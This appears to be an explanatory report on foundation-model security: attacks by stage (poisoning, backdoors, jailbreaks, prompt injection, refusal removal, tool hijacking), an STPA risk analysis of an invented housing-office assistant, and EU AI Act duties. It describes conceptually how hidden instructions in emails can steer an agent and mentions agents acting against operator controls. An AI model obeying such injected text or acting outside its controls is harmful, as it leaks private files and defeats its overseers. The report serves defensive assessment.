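# Security risks of foundation models and how to assess them technically, legally and in use

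## Why foundation models have security problems that ordinary software does not

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for other systems. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) list four main classes in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*: language models, models that take in images or other media and return text, image generators and video generators. European Union law regulates foundation models as general-purpose AI models.

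Firms and public bodies now build foundation models into products that read mail, write code and answer the public. An attacker can reach a model through its training data, the text it reads or the answers it gives, or by stealing the file that holds it. Older computer security methods still apply to the machines and networks around the model, but they fit the model itself less well because of how developers make it and how products use it.

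### From training to an agent at work

A foundation model is a neural network made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Software turns the input into numbers, passes them through one layer after another and produces an output, which for a language model is a prediction of the text that comes next. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

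Training sets a model's weights in two main stages, described in Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next word well. For example, the most likely word after "four score and seven" is "years". In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations, or has people or other AI models grade its answers. Rescorla puts the cost of the initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model later is much cheaper.

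The prompt is the text that goes into a finished model. A product builder, the firm that makes a product on someone else's model, usually puts its own standing instructions (the system prompt) before the user's text. The model by itself only returns text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, connects it to programs, called tools, that search files, send mail or run code.

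In an example invented for this report, a housing office uses an assistant that a software firm built on a hosted foundation model. An applicant writes to ask how her case is progressing.

1. The wrapper sends the model the system prompt, the applicant's email and a list of the tools, with a description of each. One tool looks up case files and another sends replies.
2. The model returns a specially formatted piece of text that names the look-up tool and the applicant's case number.
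3. The wrapper recognises the format, runs the look-up and adds the contents of the file to the model's input. No member of staff sees this happen.
4. The model processes the longer input and returns a second tool request, this time for a reply that gives the date of the next decision.
5. The wrapper sends the email. The model then returns ordinary text reporting that the task is complete, and the run ends.

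The model has no direct access to the mail system. It produces text, which the wrapper turns into actions, so an error that would have been a wrong answer in a chat window becomes a wrong letter or a deleted file. The product builder can also give the agent new abilities without changing the model, by adding a tool and a description of it. In step 1, a stranger's email entered the same input as the office's own instructions, which causes much of the trouble.

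### Security and safety

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, so one applicant does not receive another's file. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intend, so case records are correct and replies follow the office's rules. Availability means that the system works when people need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps these three for generative AI, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. It adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting a system past its owner's restrictions.

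Specialists usually separate security, which concerns adversaries, from safety, which concerns accidents, though they draw the line in two slightly different ways. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world outside it, and security as protecting the system against malicious people. Rescorla looks only at intent, so a failure is a safety matter if nobody involved is malicious.

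The distinction matters in practice because past data give a fair estimate of how often accidents will happen, but not attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to trigger every time a failure that would occur by chance only once in a million times. If the housing office handles 50,000 emails a year, chance alone would produce such a failure about once in twenty years, but an attacker who knew the trigger could cause it at any time. Qi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the dispute over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Critics argue that a jailbroken model's bomb-making advice is too naive to be useful. They may be right about present harm, but the protection has still failed, and the same failure would matter more in a more capable model.

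Security and safety overlap in practice. Some people type hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Others do not know what limits the developer has set, or have had a harmless request refused and try again, pleading that they will lose their job without help. A successful attack can also cause the same harm that safety work is meant to prevent.

Agents add a case that fits neither side well, because security can fail without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, undirected by its operator or any adversary, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. SI stands for super intelligence, the term NIST's documents of late 2026 use where earlier ones said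 AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks on these systems together with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This is sensible for the housing office because, if the assistant sends a file to the wrong person, staff must contain the leak before they know whether a mistake or a hidden instruction caused it.

### What sets these models apart

In most software, programmers can keep commands separate from the data those commands act on. Databases are the standard example. Early websites inserted whatever a visitor typed into a form directly into a command in SQL, the usual database language, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, which prevents the database engine from running the text as a command.

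This cure cannot be applied to language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Product builders put markers around outside text, and developers train models to give instructions priority over data. These measures make attacks harder, but the underlying technology has no built-in separation between instructions and data. He therefore thinks a complete cure may never come, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. So anyone who can email the housing office can try to give its assistant orders, an attack called prompt injection.

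A flaw in a foundation model's learned behaviour cannot be traced to a faulty line of code, because that behaviour comes from training and is spread over billions of weights that nobody wrote. When a payroll program miscalculates a deduction, by contrast, a programmer can find the error, correct it and test the correction. Bommasani and colleagues call the way models acquire behaviour emergence. Their example is GPT-3, which could take on a new task from a description in the prompt, although its makers had neither trained it to do so nor expected it. Flaws come about in the same way. A developer who learns of one can fine-tune the model further or filter its inputs and outputs. Both help, but neither isolates the fault, and further training can change behaviour elsewhere. Rescorla recalls the attempt to make the chatbot Grok less "woke", after which it called itself "MechaHitler". A customer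 who downloads a model also cannot tell from reading its weights whether somebody trained it to misbehave in chosen situations.

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). An office that buys an AI assistant should expect security work to continue for as long as it uses the product.

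The amount of training data also makes foundation models hard to secure. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 520 billion weights efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens. A person reading five tokens a second nonstop would need about 70,000 years to read them all. Developers therefore use automated tools to collect text from many sources and filter it, and an attacker who controls some of those sources can plant material. Some datasets, for example, are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace the pages' contents. Filters catch some of the planted material, but Rescorla doubts that they can catch all of it, because the developer has no independent record of which statements in the data are true.

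Many products are built on the same foundation model and inherit its flaws. Bommasani and colleagues named this homogenisation in 2021, when almost all leading language systems were already adaptations of a handful of models. A repair to the shared model benefits every product that adopts it, but a flaw in the model is a single point of failure for all of them. The firm that built the housing office's assistant may therefore ship such a flaw without having made a mistake of its own. Ordinary software also has shared components, and a bug in a popular code library can expose thousands of programs at once. But the library's owner can usually publish a corrected version that removes the bug, while a model's developer can often only make the flaw harder to exploit. Attacks can also transfer between models. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack strings that researchers compute on a model with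 public weights and that then work on hosted models whose weights the researchers have never seen.

A chatbot will also often give different replies to the same prompt, because the software commonly picks each next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model assigns. A tester therefore learns little from seeing an attack fail once, and an attacker can try again. Small changes of wording can also change the reply, so a model that behaves well on one input may behave badly on another that looks almost the same.

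Finally, anyone who obtains a copy of the weights has the model. Thieves can copy ordinary programs too, but a model's weights hold the result of very expensive training, and they encode both its abilities and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune the refusals away. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, which lets customers keep their data on their own machines. Developers cannot recall published weights, so any new method of removing the refusals, even one found a year later, works on every copy already in circulation. Even without the weights, a competitor can imitate part of a hosted model by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

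### Who may distrust whom

Rescorla describes the usual AI deployment as a system of independent, mutually suspicious parties, any of which can make the whole system misbehave. The housing office's assistant involves six such parties.

- The developer trains the foundation model and, in this case, hosts it. It receives everything the assistant processes and can change the model at any time.
- Data sources are the websites, publishers and others whose material the developer used for training. They decide what their pages contain.
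- The product builder is the software firm that wrote the wrapper and the system prompt and chose the tools.
- The deployer is the housing office, which decides what the assistant may do and which records it may open.
- Users are the caseworkers who give the assistant instructions.
- Outside senders are the applicants and anyone else whose text reaches the model, including the owners of web pages that an agent opens.

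People can have reason to distrust each other even when no one involved is a criminal. Artists worried about the use of their work can treat their images with Nightshade, a tool that makes them harmful as training data. A developer that keeps its promises about customer data may still have to hand it over. In litigation with the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs. Some of the people at risk, such as the housing applicant, have no dealings with most of the firms involved. Rescorla gives the example of software that transcribes medical visits. The patient has chosen only the clinic, but their words may also pass through the transcription company, the developer of the model and the supplier of the records system.

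A party's role in this arrangement determines how it can attack. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities: control of some training data, the ability to send queries, control of documents or pages that the model will read, and control of the model through its weights or a fine-tuning service. A data source controls some training data from the start, a caseworker can send queries, and an applicant needs only an email address to send text that the model will read.

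### Attacks by stage

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those on training and those on the model in use. The table also separates out weight storage and agent actions, because the weights need protection even when nobody is querying the model, and an agent's actions can do damage that an answer alone would not.

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker does | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
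| Training | Data poisoning | Plants material in sources from which the developer collects data | Integrity, sometimes availability |
| Training | Backdoor | Trains in hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | Integrity |
| Storage | Theft of weights | Breaks into the machines that hold the weights and copies them | Confidentiality |
| Storage | Removal of refusals | Fine-tunes a stolen or published copy until it stops refusing | Limits on misuse |
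| Use | Jailbreak | Words a request so that the model does what its developer trained it to refuse | Limits on misuse |
| Use | Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that the model reads for someone else | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Use | Extraction of training text | Queries the model until it reproduces passages from its training data | Confidentiality |
| Use | Unauthorised distillation | Collects answers in bulk and trains another model on them | Confidentiality |
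| Use | Overloading | Sends inputs that take unusually heavy computation | Availability |
| Action | Hijacking of tools | Steers an agent into sending, changing or deleting something | All of these |

Official guidance is growing fastest on the subject of the last row. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 catalogue. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents, has a separate index for them, and is open for comment until 18 December.

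All the attacks in the table target a model or a system built on one. Criminals also use models to attack other people. Rescorla mentions a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs after fraudsters cloned his business partner's voice. The fraudsters didn't have to break into an AI system, and the remedy is better ways of checking who is calling. In its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025, NIST also treats securing AI components and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work. The two overlap when someone jailbreaks a model to write malicious software with it, or when an agent itself breaks into other systems. The rest of this report deals mainly with attacks on models.

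A socio-technical system's behaviour depends on people, organisations and rules as much as on its technology. A socio-technical assessment of the housing office's assistant therefore examines the model, the software around it, the staff who use it, the firms that supply it and the laws that apply to them.

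## Setting the scope: the model, the product and the people who use it

An assessor first has to decide what to assess. She could test the foundation model alone by sending it prompts and reading its responses. She could test the finished product, with its system prompt, filters and tools. Or she could study the product in use, including the caseworkers who rely on it and the applicants whose files it opens. Her tests will not reveal faults outside the scope she chooses.

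Most testing has focused on the model itself. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected the evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Few looked at how people use a system or how it affects institutions, and three quarters dealt with text output.

### Reasons to look beyond the model

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it serves different groups equally well and whether users rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. They use misinformation as an example. A capability test can show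 how often a model states falsehoods, but whether those falsehoods mislead anyone depends on who reads them and how the product labels them. Any damage to public knowledge depends on factors such as fact-checking institutions.

Assessors can work on the layers in any order or all at once. For the housing office, a capability test would measure how often the model obeys an instruction hidden in an applicant's email. A study of human interaction would examine whether a caseworker notices that the resulting draft is odd. At the systemic layer, the office might ask whether applicants stop mentioning illness or violence once they hear that software reads their files.

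In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question has no meaning until someone specifies the context of use. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment behind it, which the model is not shown. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so they look to mail scanners and lists of bad links for the defence.

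The housing office has the same difficulty with incoming mail. Suppose someone writes, "I am Ms Okafor's new support worker, please send me her latest assessment." An honest request and a dishonest one could have the same wording, so no amount of training would enable the model to tell them apart. A caseworker could distinguish them by checking whether Ms Okafor has authorised a representative.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, though, and they think their argument applies less strongly to hostile inputs such as prompt injection, which is the greater worry for the housing office. They also make an exception for material that is harmful whoever holds it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

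*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a later essay by the same pair, describes a sepsis prediction tool sold by Epic, a maker of hospital software. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on what doctors already suspected. The gap between test and use is more worrying because the tool is much simpler than a foundation model.

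*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (Mulligan, Marda and Wang, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a whole system may still be unsafe even if every organisation tests its own part well. It distinguishes hazards, which are possibilities of future harm, from harms that have happened, and criticises rules that leave each firm to reduce the hazards in its own component. It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, after which recovery efforts concentrated on the broken levee and led to a flood control system costing $14.5 billion, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. At the housing office, the developer might train the model to resist hidden instructions, the software firm might add a filter for abusive language, and the manager might teach staff to spot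 phishing. All three could report progress while the assistant could still send any file to any address.

Mulligan and colleagues would therefore start from the harm and work backwards to the components. They also borrow the car industry's idea that manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it. By that standard, an assessment of the assistant should account for a caseworker sharing a login in a busy week, even if the manual prohibits it.

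Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, reaches a similar position from system safety, a branch of engineering developed for aircraft, missiles and other complex machines. A single component can be reliable, meaning that it does what its specification requires, but safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and their work instructions. Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face recognition system may work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute people. Weather models make mistakes, but crews can still fly safely because they get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

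The weather example needs care when there is an attacker, because he can search for an email that gets past both the model and the person checking it. An unreliable model is tolerable only if the safeguard behind it does not fail on the same input. A second language model that reads the same email may fail on it too, whereas a few lines of ordinary code that compare two email addresses will not.

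### Reasons to begin with the model

There is also a good case for putting most of the effort into the model. A developer who makes a shared model less likely to obey hidden instructions improves every product built on it, including those whose builders have no security staff. With a hosted model, only the developer has the weights and the training records, so the housing office could not check them for a backdoor. Although Weidinger and colleagues are interested in context, they give developers the primary responsibility for capability evaluation.

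In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe agrees with much of their essay but objects to blanket statements, because some protections make most sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. An example in Mulligan and colleagues' own essay supports him. They ask how to keep intimate images that people never agreed to share out of AI systems, and one of their answers is to make the firms that compile training datasets remove them. In this case, working backwards from the harm leads to a step before the model is trained, where one clean-up protects every model trained on the data.

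Wide assessments are also slow and hard to compare. A tester can run the same prompts on successive models and a competitor's, but a study of twelve caseworkers takes weeks, and its results may not hold in the next town, where the staff and procedures differ. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that some effects on users appear only after long exposure. Direct effects on society may not be known until after release, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

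The table shows what an assessment can deliver under each choice of boundary. In the last column, the entries for the model, use and wider effects follow Weidinger and colleagues.

| What the assessor examines | What it can show | What it cannot show | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | What the model can do, what it refuses, how often it obeys planted instructions in a given test | Whether a bad output leads to any loss in a particular product | The developer, with outside auditors as a check |
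| The finished product | Which files and addresses the tools can reach, and whether filters and permissions stop a bad request | What staff do with drafts and warnings on a busy day | The product builder, or a tester it admits |
| The product in use | Whether people notice errors, follow procedures and find ways around them | Whether the next office would behave the same way | The product builder and the deployer |
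| Wider effects | Changes in trust, access to services or dependence on one supplier | Which component caused them, in many cases | Public bodies, researchers and groups that represent those affected |

The right scope for an assessment depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model can write malicious software or reproduces its training text can learn most of the answer by testing the model. The housing office wants to know whether a confidential file could leak. A model test can measure how often the model obeys hidden instructions under test conditions, but that rate has no fixed relation to the number of leaked files. A model that often obeys such instructions may do little damage if the reply tool can write only to the applicant's own address. If the tool can write to anyone, files could leak even when the model is very resistant, because a persistent attacker needs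 to succeed only once.

Mulligan and colleagues recommend that deployers assess only the harms of their own uses of AI. That suits a small public body, which cannot investigate every risk of a general-purpose system. It needs a method for naming the outcomes it must prevent and then tracing which parts of the model, the product and the office could contribute to them.

### Five steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how a system could cause a loss before it does. Engineers use it for aircraft and self-driving vehicles. It is based on the work of Nancy Leveson, from whom Dobbe also takes most of his argument. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it.

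Older methods divide a machine into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. This works if the parts behave the same alone as together and interact only in direct, known ways. Leveson and Thomas collect accidents in which these conditions did not hold. In one, a rental company on the coast of Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as their makers intended and disabled the cars. On arrival no one could drive the cars off, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks came.

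STPA therefore examines control. A controller is a person, organisation or piece of software that gives commands to something else and gets information back. For example, air traffic control prevents all the airlines from trying to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, even though each might have a good reason to. STPA has five steps for finding where such control could go wrong.

1. **Name the losses.** A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to prevent, such as a death or the exposure of a secret.
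2. **Name the hazards.** *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. Two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard, and the gust that pushes one into the other is an outside condition.
3. **Draw who controls what.** The analyst draws every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives, with the most powerful controllers at the top.
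4. **Find unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when needed, give it when it does harm, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or keep it up too long. For each case the analyst works out why it might happen.
5. **Write constraints.** A constraint turns a hazard or an unsafe action around and states what the system must never do, or must always do.

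The method suits security because it assumes the worst conditions, which an attacker may create. It can show that a leak is possible and by what route, but the same assumption prevents it from estimating how often leaks will happen.

How well STPA works is harder to judge. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons it found every cause that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they are its leading advocates, and their summary doesn't establish how complete any one analysis is. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) counts STPA among methods that are rigorous but labour-intensive. It may still be cheaper than the older methods, which also take a great deal of work. Some engineers now use language models to speed up the analysis, which introduces new hazards. The same paper applies STPA to one such tool, and the hazards it finds include that a doctored system description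 could steer the analysis and that a report could go out with unresolved errors.

### STPA applied to a calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. There is no attacker, and all three tools work correctly.

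They begin by listing everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, such as other attendees. They then list what these people value and turn each value into a loss. A leak of private details is a loss to the user, who values privacy, and a late notice is a loss to attendees, who value prompt news. Next they look for behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it. Notices must contain only essential event details and no private information unless the user allows it, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about a change. This is a shortened form of STPA that moves from losses to behaviour without a diagram of controllers. Omitting the diagram is reasonable for one user and one calendar, but riskier when several firms can each change the product.

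A model might ignore requirements written in plain English, so Doshi and colleagues translate them into rules that ordinary software can enforce. The first rule makes event details private to attendees, treats anything derived from private data as at least as private, and bars emails from including data their recipients may not see. The second requires every change to an event to lead directly to one email to each attendee. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool request before it runs. It would block some data flows, require others, allow some without asking the user, and refer doubtful ones to the user. The program needs labels on the data to do this, so Doshi and colleagues propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool would have to declare what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output can be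 trusted.

They checked the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser examines every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email, but found none once the rules were added. Harmless sequences, such as moving a meeting and notifying the participants, were still possible.

This is good evidence that the rules fit together and block the leaks included in the model. But the check involved no language model, real calendar or mail server, so it did not test a working agent, and a sequence longer than the limit could still contain a leak. It also relied on the labels being correct, so an appointment wrongly marked as public would pass. Doshi and colleagues leave to later work how many risky interactions the process catches with real tools, how much effort the labels take and whether users tire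 of confirming actions. An assessor can use their method for deriving rules now, but would have to test the enforcement in her own product.

### The housing office in full

The housing office and all the details and figures about it are invented. The office runs the waiting list for social housing in a medium-sized town. Twelve caseworkers and a manager look after about 6,000 open case files. Each file contains the applicant's address, income, medical evidence and reasons for needing to move, which sometimes include violence at home. The software firm that built the assistant sells the same product to other councils.

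The assistant has three tools. The mail tool opens messages and attachments in the office's shared mailbox. The case tool fetches files by name or number. It can open all 6,000 files because caseworkers cover for one another. The reply tool can send email to any address. The assistant answers routine questions without help. For everything else, it writes a draft, which a caseworker reads and sends.

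About 2,000 emails a month come from strangers, meaning people whose identity the office has not checked. Most are applicants, relatives, landlords and charities, but anyone who finds the address can write to it. The rest of the 50,000 emails a year come from colleagues and partner organisations.

### One loss worked through

The loss is that a case file, or part of one, reaches someone who is not entitled to see it.

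In STPA, the hazards are states that the office and its suppliers can prevent. The first is that a reply containing file material is about to go to an address that does not belong to an entitled person. The second is that the model's input contains one applicant's file together with text written by somebody else. The arrival of a malicious email belongs to the worst-case conditions outside the system, because the office cannot stop strangers from writing.

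The next step is to write down the controllers.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Caseworkers and the assistant's settings | Procedures, access rights | Complaints, staff reports |
| Caseworker | The assistant and its drafts | Instructions, approval or rejection | The draft on the screen |
| Software firm | The wrapper | System prompt, tool permissions | Fault reports from customers |
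| Developer | The model | Training, updates | Its own tests and any usage data it may keep |
| Model | The tools, through the wrapper | Requests to open a file or send a reply | The text that each tool returns |
| Wrapper | The mail and case systems | Running or refusing each request | Success and error messages |

The first column does not list strangers, but a stranger can become an unplanned controller through prompt injection. The last column also has a gap. When the assistant sends a routine reply, the wrapper receives only confirmation that the mail system accepted it. The manager will find out about a misdirected file only if the recipient reports it or the applicant complains.

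Each of the four kinds of unsafe control action yields something for this loss:

- The wrapper fails to refuse a reply that contains file material and has the wrong recipient.
- The model requests the file of someone other than the sender.
- A caseworker approves a draft before checking who will receive it.
- The wrapper keeps one applicant's file in the model's input after the work is done, and the next stranger's email joins it there.

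The causes can be ordinary. Two applicants may share a name, the supposed support worker may write a polite and convincing request, or a caseworker who has approved forty good drafts since lunch may not look closely at the next one. A hidden instruction is another possible cause. The same constraints can deal with several of these causes at once.

1. The case tool opens only one file in each run, the one whose recorded email address matches the sender's.
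2. Once a run has opened a file, the reply tool sends only to the address recorded in that file.
3. The wrapper clears the model's input before it processes the next email.
4. Any other request for a file, or any reply to a different address, waits for a caseworker, whose screen shows the recipient and the applicant side by side.
5. The manager receives a weekly list of outside addresses to which replies went after a file was open.

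The software firm can enforce the first three rules in ordinary code, which works whatever the model writes. The second rule treats every reply as confidential once a file is open, because software cannot reliably recognise a paraphrase of a medical note. The first two rules also limit the harm from a forged sender address. If an attacker poses as Ms Okafor, the case tool opens her file, but the reply goes to the real Ms Okafor. The rules reduce automation, so charities and landlords with proper authority will wait longer for an answer, and caseworkers will have more to approve.

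Ms Okafor's details can still reach the wrong person in two ways. An attacker can write to a caseworker as Ms Okafor and ask the office to record a new email address. If the caseworker agrees, the next routine enquiry sends her details to the attacker, even though every rule is still in force. The second way needs no attack. Ms Okafor may have left a violent partner who still reads the mailbox they used to share. The assistant then writes to the correct address and nothing malfunctions, but he learns where she lives now. Nobody would find this problem by testing the parts one at a time.

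The assessment therefore has to include the procedure for changing an applicant's address, even though it involves no AI. It also has to include the wrapper, the three tools' permissions and how caseworkers approve drafts. It can leave out questions the developer is better placed to answer, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The office needs the developer to give notice before the model changes and to provide evidence of how often the model follows hidden instructions, since caseworkers will have to catch the results.

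The loss is still not fully defined, because it is not yet clear who is entitled to see a file. A relative, a landlord, a doctor and a charity with a signed authority may each be entitled to different parts of it, or to none. Until someone works out what the law allows, the software firm cannot finish the fourth rule, and a tester who sees a file go to a landlord cannot tell whether she has found a leak.

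## Working out which legal duties apply and what they require in technical terms

Suppose a tester sends the housing office's AI assistant a hundred emails from an invented landlord asking how a tenant's application is going, and three of the replies quote the tenant's medical evidence. The tester needs the office's lawyer to tell her whether these are leaks, but he also needs her results to assess whether the supplier has met its duty to provide an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. He cannot say whether three failures in a hundred meets that standard until he knows what she tried, how often a stranger could repeat it and which files the assistant could reach.

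The assessor and the lawyer need to exchange information more than once. Whether a strict security duty applies to a product can depend on what the product does with a case file, which is a technical question. The duty then determines which attacks to test. The tests may show that the product does something its supplier never described, which can move it into a different legal class. An assessor who consults the lawyer only at the start, or only after finishing the report, will miss this.

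The European Union's AI Act is a good example because its text names particular attacks on machine learning. From here on, the invented town is in an EU member state.

### Two providers and a deployer

The Act assigns duties by role. The definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the housing example, the developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system built on it. The office is still the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

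Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, and its duties fall on the system's provider. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the closest reading of it. Paragraph 1 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the provider must have technical measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". A tester can build a plan directly from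 most of this list.

The level of resilience the Act requires depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act accepts that some risk will remain. Nolte and colleagues point out that a system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. They suggest that providers have more control over accidents than over attackers. This is less convincing for an agent, because the software firm decides which tools an attacker can reach, and those tools largely determine the damage.

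Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4 includes organisational ones. A deployer of a high-risk system must take organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions, which partly makes up for this omission. The office's procedure for changing an applicant's email address could still fall outside both duties if the instructions don't mention it.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk from the most capable models that could significantly affect the market, public health, security or society. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 520 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a hundred times as many as GPT-3, and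 would fall under the article.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "an adequate level of cybersecurity". The recital explaining the cybersecurity duty mentions model leaks, theft and the circumvention of safety measures. But Nolte and colleagues found no counterpart to the robustness duty in Article 15, so Article 55 does not explicitly require the developer to keep the model reliable when, for example, the style of incoming text changes.

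The Act sets no cybersecurity duty for other general-purpose models. If the software firm builds on one of them and the assistant is not high-risk, neither Article 15 nor Article 55 applies to anyone in the housing example.

### The dates now in force

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The stated reasons were late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

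| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as access to public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

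The last row comes from Article 111, which gives a grace period to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. According to the European Union's amending regulation, further copies of the same type and model are also covered. Any significant change to the design ends the protection.

It is hard to decide what counts as a significant change to a product built on a hosted model. The software firm might leave its own code unchanged for two years while the developer replaces the model twice. Replacing the model probably counts, but a small round of extra fine-tuning may not. To support a claim either way, the firm needs a record of model versions and a test set that it runs before and after each change.

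### Where the legal terms and the measurements differ

Nolte and colleagues, who work at the University of Tübingen and IBM Research, identified four difficulties that affect the whole of Article 15.

Machine learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to inputs that somebody has altered on purpose. The Act treats this as cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for coping with accidents. A supplier's "robustness evaluation" may therefore contain evidence for paragraph 4, paragraph 5 or both, and the assessor has to look at what the testers did. Recital 27 of the Act, however, uses "technical robustness" for resistance to attacks, apparently a leftover from ethics guidelines of 2019. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose certificates can prove compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, counts accidents as well as attacks as cyber threats.

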